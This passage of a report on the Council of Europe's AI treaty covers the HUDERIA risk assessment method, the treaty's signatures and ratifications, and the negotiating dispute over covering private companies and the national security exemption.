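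Penninckx described the exemptions for national security and research as "limited". The research exemption is limited, because the treaty still covers tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But the national security exemption is broad, because a state need not apply the treaty to any activity that protects its national security interests, although it must still respect international law. Penninckx was right that the treaty covers both the public and private sectors, but he did not mention that it lets states choose how to cover private companies. In both presentations, he correctly said that national authorities decide on bans.

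Some of the differences between the two presentations reflect changes in the treaty's text. In December, the extra safeguards applied when a system "substantially informs or takes" a decision affecting human rights, but by May they applied when a system "significantly impacts" those rights. The new test can cover a system that harms people without making or informing a decision about them, but it excludes minor effects. The May slides also included the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the drafters had chosen to avoid adding another definition.

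The most noticeable addition was a slide about which activities the treaty covers. Penninckx had not discussed this in December, when the states were still arguing about private companies.

### HUDERIA in practice

The Zero Draft would have required states to base their risk assessments on a model in its appendix. In January 2023 the committee accepted Schneider's proposal to develop the model separately, as non-binding guidance. This became HUDERIA, which the CAI adopted in November 2024. The secretariat and its consultant David Leslie had presented a five-step outline in 2022.

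Suppose a public employment office wants software that predicts which jobseekers will stay unemployed longest, so that it can decide who gets training.

1. The office looks at the context. Employment is a sensitive area, the software's score would strongly influence a decision, and the past data may reflect discrimination.
2. It talks to people the system would affect, such as older jobseekers, disabled people and the office's own advisers.
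3. It assesses the impact. It might find that the software mistakes a career break for childcare for a lack of interest in work, and so gives many mothers the wrong score. It would ask how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, how likely it is and whether the office could undo it.
4. It reduces the risk, perhaps by removing that information, letting advisers overrule the score and giving jobseekers a way to appeal.
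5. It repeats the assessment when the software or the job market changes.

A jobseeker could not sue the office just for skipping HUDERIA, but a government can write the same steps into its own law. The secretariat designed the method to leave such choices to national authorities because it assumed they know local conditions better. The disadvantage is that a government with little interest can ignore the method.

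### His views beyond the treaty

Penninckx has said much less publicly about AI than Kleijssen, and his other appearances were mostly about the media and digital skills. In 2020 Véronique Leblanc interviewed him for Agence Europe about media freedom during the Covid-19 pandemic. She introduced him as the expected next media freedom representative of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which is separate from the Council of Europe. The post went to Teresa Ribeiro of Portugal, and Penninckx stayed in Strasbourg.

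In a June 2025 interview with the European Seniors' Union, Penninckx mentioned AI only in a list of subjects his department had handled. He said the work had taught him that digital change affects every generation, and he wanted older people to help shape policy as well as benefit from it. He had also accepted an invitation from a European commissioner to join a coalition on digital inclusion.

Penninckx also speaks about disinformation. *Patrick Penninckx*, a profile by the conference organiser Boussias Events, announces a talk on how false information damages democracy, media freedom and public trust, and on what communications professionals can do about it. The profile adds little to what is known of his views on the AI treaty.

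### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but one ratification, by the EU. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state of the Council, so the treaty needed four more ratifications, including three from member states.

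The treaty is therefore not in force in December 2026. Even if four states had ratified it the day after that record, it could not take effect before 1 February 2027.

Fifteen of the signatories are Council members outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. The only non-EU members that have not signed are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. No EU country has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will most likely have to come from the fifteen.

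Signatures from other continents partly support Penninckx's claim that the treaty is global. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, but the other six non-member states in the negotiation have not: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. None of the five that signed had ratified the treaty by October 2026.

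## The dispute over private companies

The hardest question in the negotiation was whether the treaty should bind states only in their own use of AI or also require them to regulate companies. The treaty puts duties only on states, so covering companies means each state has to make and enforce rules for them. The Council's staff helped write the early drafts, so the history of this clause shows how well a staff draft survived a disagreement between governments.

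### How the clause changed

Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the first Zero Draft as covering only public-sector systems. Several delegations then asked for the treaty to cover companies, though the United Kingdom did not. The Revised Zero Draft of January 2023 covered public and private actors.

The United States, by contrast, proposed around the start of June 2023 that the treaty should cover only AI used by or for the state, unless a country chose to "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply" beyond that. The wording comes from a Euractiv article reposted as *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023). The states later narrowed the question to three options, which the committee published in its draft of 18 December 2023.

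Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to score recorded job interviews, and the software gives low marks to applicants who stammer. What the state would have to do about it depends on the version:

| Version | Rule for companies | What the state would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revised Zero Draft, January 2023 | Same as for public bodies | Make the chain assess the risk, tell applicants about the software and let them ask for human review |
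| US proposal, June 2023 | None, unless the state opts in | Nothing, unless it has opted in |
| December 2023, Option A | Same as for public bodies | Apply the treaty's principles and safeguards to the chain |
| December 2023, Option B | State takes "appropriate steps" | Take some action, which the draft does not specify |
| December 2023, Option C | Treaty covers companies, but states may act "progressively" | Start with guidance, perhaps, and legislate later |
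| Adopted treaty, May 2024 | State must address the risks and declare how | Either apply the treaty's principles and duties to the chain or take "other appropriate measures" |

Under the adopted Article 3, the treaty applies in full if a public hospital uses the same software or pays a recruitment firm to use it. A state that chose "other appropriate measures" might rely on its disability discrimination law and some advice to employers to cover the supermarket. The treaty does not specify whether that would be enough. A state can change its declaration at any time, but it cannot use the clause to reduce its existing human rights obligations.

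The adopted text requires states to do something about private companies, whereas the June proposal would have let them ignore companies altogether. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, therefore goes a little too far in calling the result a victory for the American opt-in. But the Revised Zero Draft's equal treatment of public and private actors was dropped, and in that sense the chair and secretariat's text did not prevail.

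### What each side wanted

Hoxtell interviewed seven people, most of them involved in the talks, and found that the American position had a lot to do with domestic law. President Biden could tell federal agencies and their contractors how to use AI, but Congress had passed no general AI law for companies. American negotiators did not want to make international commitments that the administration had no power to carry out. They also saw the treaty as a way for democracies to agree on how governments should use AI.

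Canada, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom supported the United States. Of the five, only the United Kingdom is a Council of Europe member and had a vote, so their main leverage was that they could refuse to join. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), they threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, and the talks reached a stalemate in January 2024.

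David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, explained the difficulty at a conference after the treaty's adoption (transcribed in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights*, 2024). He said a treaty normally raises existing national standards, but most countries had no AI law to start from. He had also argued that Canada had no reason to build a treaty around the EU's AI Act.

In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), three American trade associations asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken to reject binding rules for industry. They warned against giving up American authority to "an unelected European body" while Congress and the states were still debating their own laws. They also feared discrimination against American companies, noting that five of the six companies the EU had designated under its Digital Markets Act were American.

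The complaint about timing was reasonable, but the complaint about authority was not, because the Council of Europe cannot regulate an American company and the United States would take on the treaty's duties only by choosing to ratify it. The companies with seats in Strasbourg were less alarmed. Hoxtell reports that they said little because they expected no new duties from the treaty, and that many stopped attending after July 2023.

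The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. It argued that AI can violate people's rights whoever uses it, and that covering both the public and private sectors would match the AI Act. But several EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about attracting many countries than about strict wording. They could accept looser wording because the AI Act would apply to companies in the EU regardless of the treaty. The Commission settled for a requirement that each state declare what it will do about companies.

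Civil society groups had no such fallback for people outside the EU. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs* reproduces an open letter in which campaigners asked for the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally. Their main reason was that companies develop and use most of the systems that put rights at risk. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch said that failing to reliably cover companies would be "a blank check for Big Tech".

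### The closed drafting meetings

The committee had excluded the observers from the drafting before this dispute became public. It made that decision in September 2022, according to the Council of Europe's report on the January 2023 meeting. Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and CAIDP, asked to join the Drafting Group or at least to watch. Four member states supported closer observation, but the committee upheld its decision.

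As a substitute, Schneider offered meetings of the full committee before and after each drafting session, and said observers would get the new text within days, with reasons for the changes. Hoxtell found that, in practice, observers had little time to comment and could not show the confidential drafts to their own members. Government officials defended the arrangement as faster and said negotiating positions had been leaking.

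How the decision came about is disputed. Statewatch quotes Euractiv, which reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for closed drafting and that the committee had never formally agreed to it. According to Euractiv's anonymous sources, American pressure led the secretariat to record the proposal in the minutes as if it were the committee's decision.

This is the most serious public allegation about how the staff used their position, although it concerns the secretariat as a whole and not Kleijssen or Penninckx personally. The official September report contradicts it, but the secretariat wrote that report. The states amended and adopted the report at the January meeting, then discussed the closed group and kept it, so they had a chance to reverse the decision even if the report was wrong.

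Kleijssen, still a director in January, told the meeting that openness and transparency mattered to the Council. In his Leiden lecture that June, he said that "uniquely, civil society and industry" were at the table. They were in the full committee, but not in the Drafting Group, where the states negotiated the wording. As ALLAI's representative, he could not attend those sessions either. He told his audience that the talks were confidential, but listeners would probably not have realised that civil society and industry were excluded from the drafting.

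The arrangement was also less unusual than he suggested. In *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes pointed out that civil society had helped shape the Council's modernised data protection convention in an open process. They traced the closed model to the cybercrime convention, whose main purpose was police cooperation.

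### Kleijssen's nuclear comparison

In the same lecture, Kleijssen said it was essential to cover companies. He argued that exempting them would be like saying that state nuclear facilities must follow safety rules "but that private ones do not".

The comparison is right about the victims, because rejection by biased software harms a job applicant as much when the employer is a supermarket as when it is a ministry. Nuclear law also supports him. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers civil nuclear power plants regardless of who owns them, and requires each state to license and inspect them.

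The best reply to the nuclear comparison is that the United States wanted each country to set its own rules for companies, and nobody in the talks proposed to free them from all rules. A fairer comparison would be a nuclear treaty that sets standards for state plants and leaves private ones to national law. That would still be a bad treaty, because fallout crosses borders. A biased interview score mostly harms people in the country where the employer uses it, so the need for a common rule is weaker. Governments also have powers that companies lack, such as imprisoning or deporting people, which is a good reason for a human rights treaty to start with the state.

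Kleijssen's position is stronger without the reference to power plants. The European Convention on Human Rights already requires states, in some circumstances, to protect people from abuses by private parties, so an AI treaty limited to public bodies would have been narrower than the law that all 46 member states had already accepted. This argument carries less weight with the United States, Canada and Japan, which are not parties to that convention.

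### What serving officials could say

Kleijssen was free to say this because he had left. Council of Europe staff work for the organisation as a whole and may not take instructions from any government. A head of department who publicly backed the EU against the United States during the negotiations would have made his own job very difficult. Penninckx took no public side while the states were arguing, but this does not show what he thought.

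Official statements after the agreement, including Penninckx's slides, are not much better as evidence, because staff have to defend a text that their member states have agreed, whatever they themselves would have preferred. The Council's announcement, which CAIDP reproduces, said that states needed the choice because their legal systems differ. The Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said the text struck "the right regulatory balance", according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty*.

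There are two better clues to what the secretariat wanted. At the EuroDIG session, Schneider said he had been convinced of the need for a treaty with global reach, "and so was the Secretariat". A year earlier, Euractiv had reported that the secretariat was tolerating the American opt-in proposal because it wanted broad participation. One anonymous source thought the secretariat also hoped the United States would pay to promote the treaty, as it already did for the cybercrime convention.

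If Euractiv was right, the secretariat was willing to consider leaving companies out in the same month that its former director called their inclusion essential. But officials could want many members without wanting weak rules, and no public evidence shows which side Penninckx or Kristian Bartholin favoured.

### Who wanted the national security exemption

Hoxtell's interviews suggest that the EU, rather than the United States, insisted on the exemption for national security. Its member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act because EU law leaves that area to national governments, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

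American officials argued that the treaty should cover security services, because a government that uses AI for repression would then have to accept limits on them or stay out of the treaty. Hoxtell attributes this account to one government participant and one civil society representative, so it does not come only from people defending the American record.

Three of the four options in the December 2023 draft limited the national security exemption to "essential" interests and allowed it if the activity complied with international law. The adopted text is looser. It drops "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that the activity complies. Hoxtell counts the reference to human rights law as a success for civil society, which had warned that governments could use the exemption to cover abuses.

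Suppose an intelligence service uses face recognition to identify people at a protest. If the state considers this a matter of national security, it does not have to apply the treaty's rules on documentation, risk assessment or complaints. The protesters can still rely on human rights law that applies independently of the treaty, including the European Convention if the state is a party to it.

### Criticism and defence of the compromise

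The Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the final draft in April 2024 but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private ...". The Assembly asked member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it. The EU's data protection supervisor called the text a "missed opportunity", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*.

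At EuroDIG, Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked the negotiators what a binding treaty adds if states may decide how to implement it, perhaps even by letting companies regulate themselves. Fairchild answered that "a half loaf is better than no loaf", and that states could strengthen the treaty later with protocols. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, admitted that his side had wanted more for fundamental rights, but said that only very general principles could keep some of the other countries on board.

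Jasper Finke, the head of the German delegation, later defended the treaty in a personal capacity. He says in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025) that it is not perfect but that the states had only about a year and a half to negotiate it. Allison Peters, an American official, praised the treaty for leaving companies room to innovate, according to Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024).

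These replies explain why the negotiators accepted the compromise, but they do not quite answer Benedek. A better answer is that a state must now say publicly how it will deal with companies and later report on this to the other parties. How useful this is depends on what states write in their declarations.

### How states have used the choice

By June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed declarations on private companies from only three of the 20 signatories. The others were not late, because states may wait until they ratify the treaty to make this declaration.

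When Norway signed the treaty in September 2024, it declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors. The Parliamentary Assembly had asked for this. The EU chose to do the same through the AI Act. That law classes recruitment software as high-risk, so the supermarket's duties in the EU would come mainly from it.

Ukraine chose the other route in May 2025, promising "other appropriate measures" without naming any. The rest of its sentence mostly repeats the treaty. If other states do the same, the public will learn very little from the declaration that the Commission fought for.

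The United States and its four allies, which fought hardest for the choice, had made no declaration by June 2026. They probably signed because of this flexibility, given the threats to stay out. The United States was the most sought-after signatory, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump.
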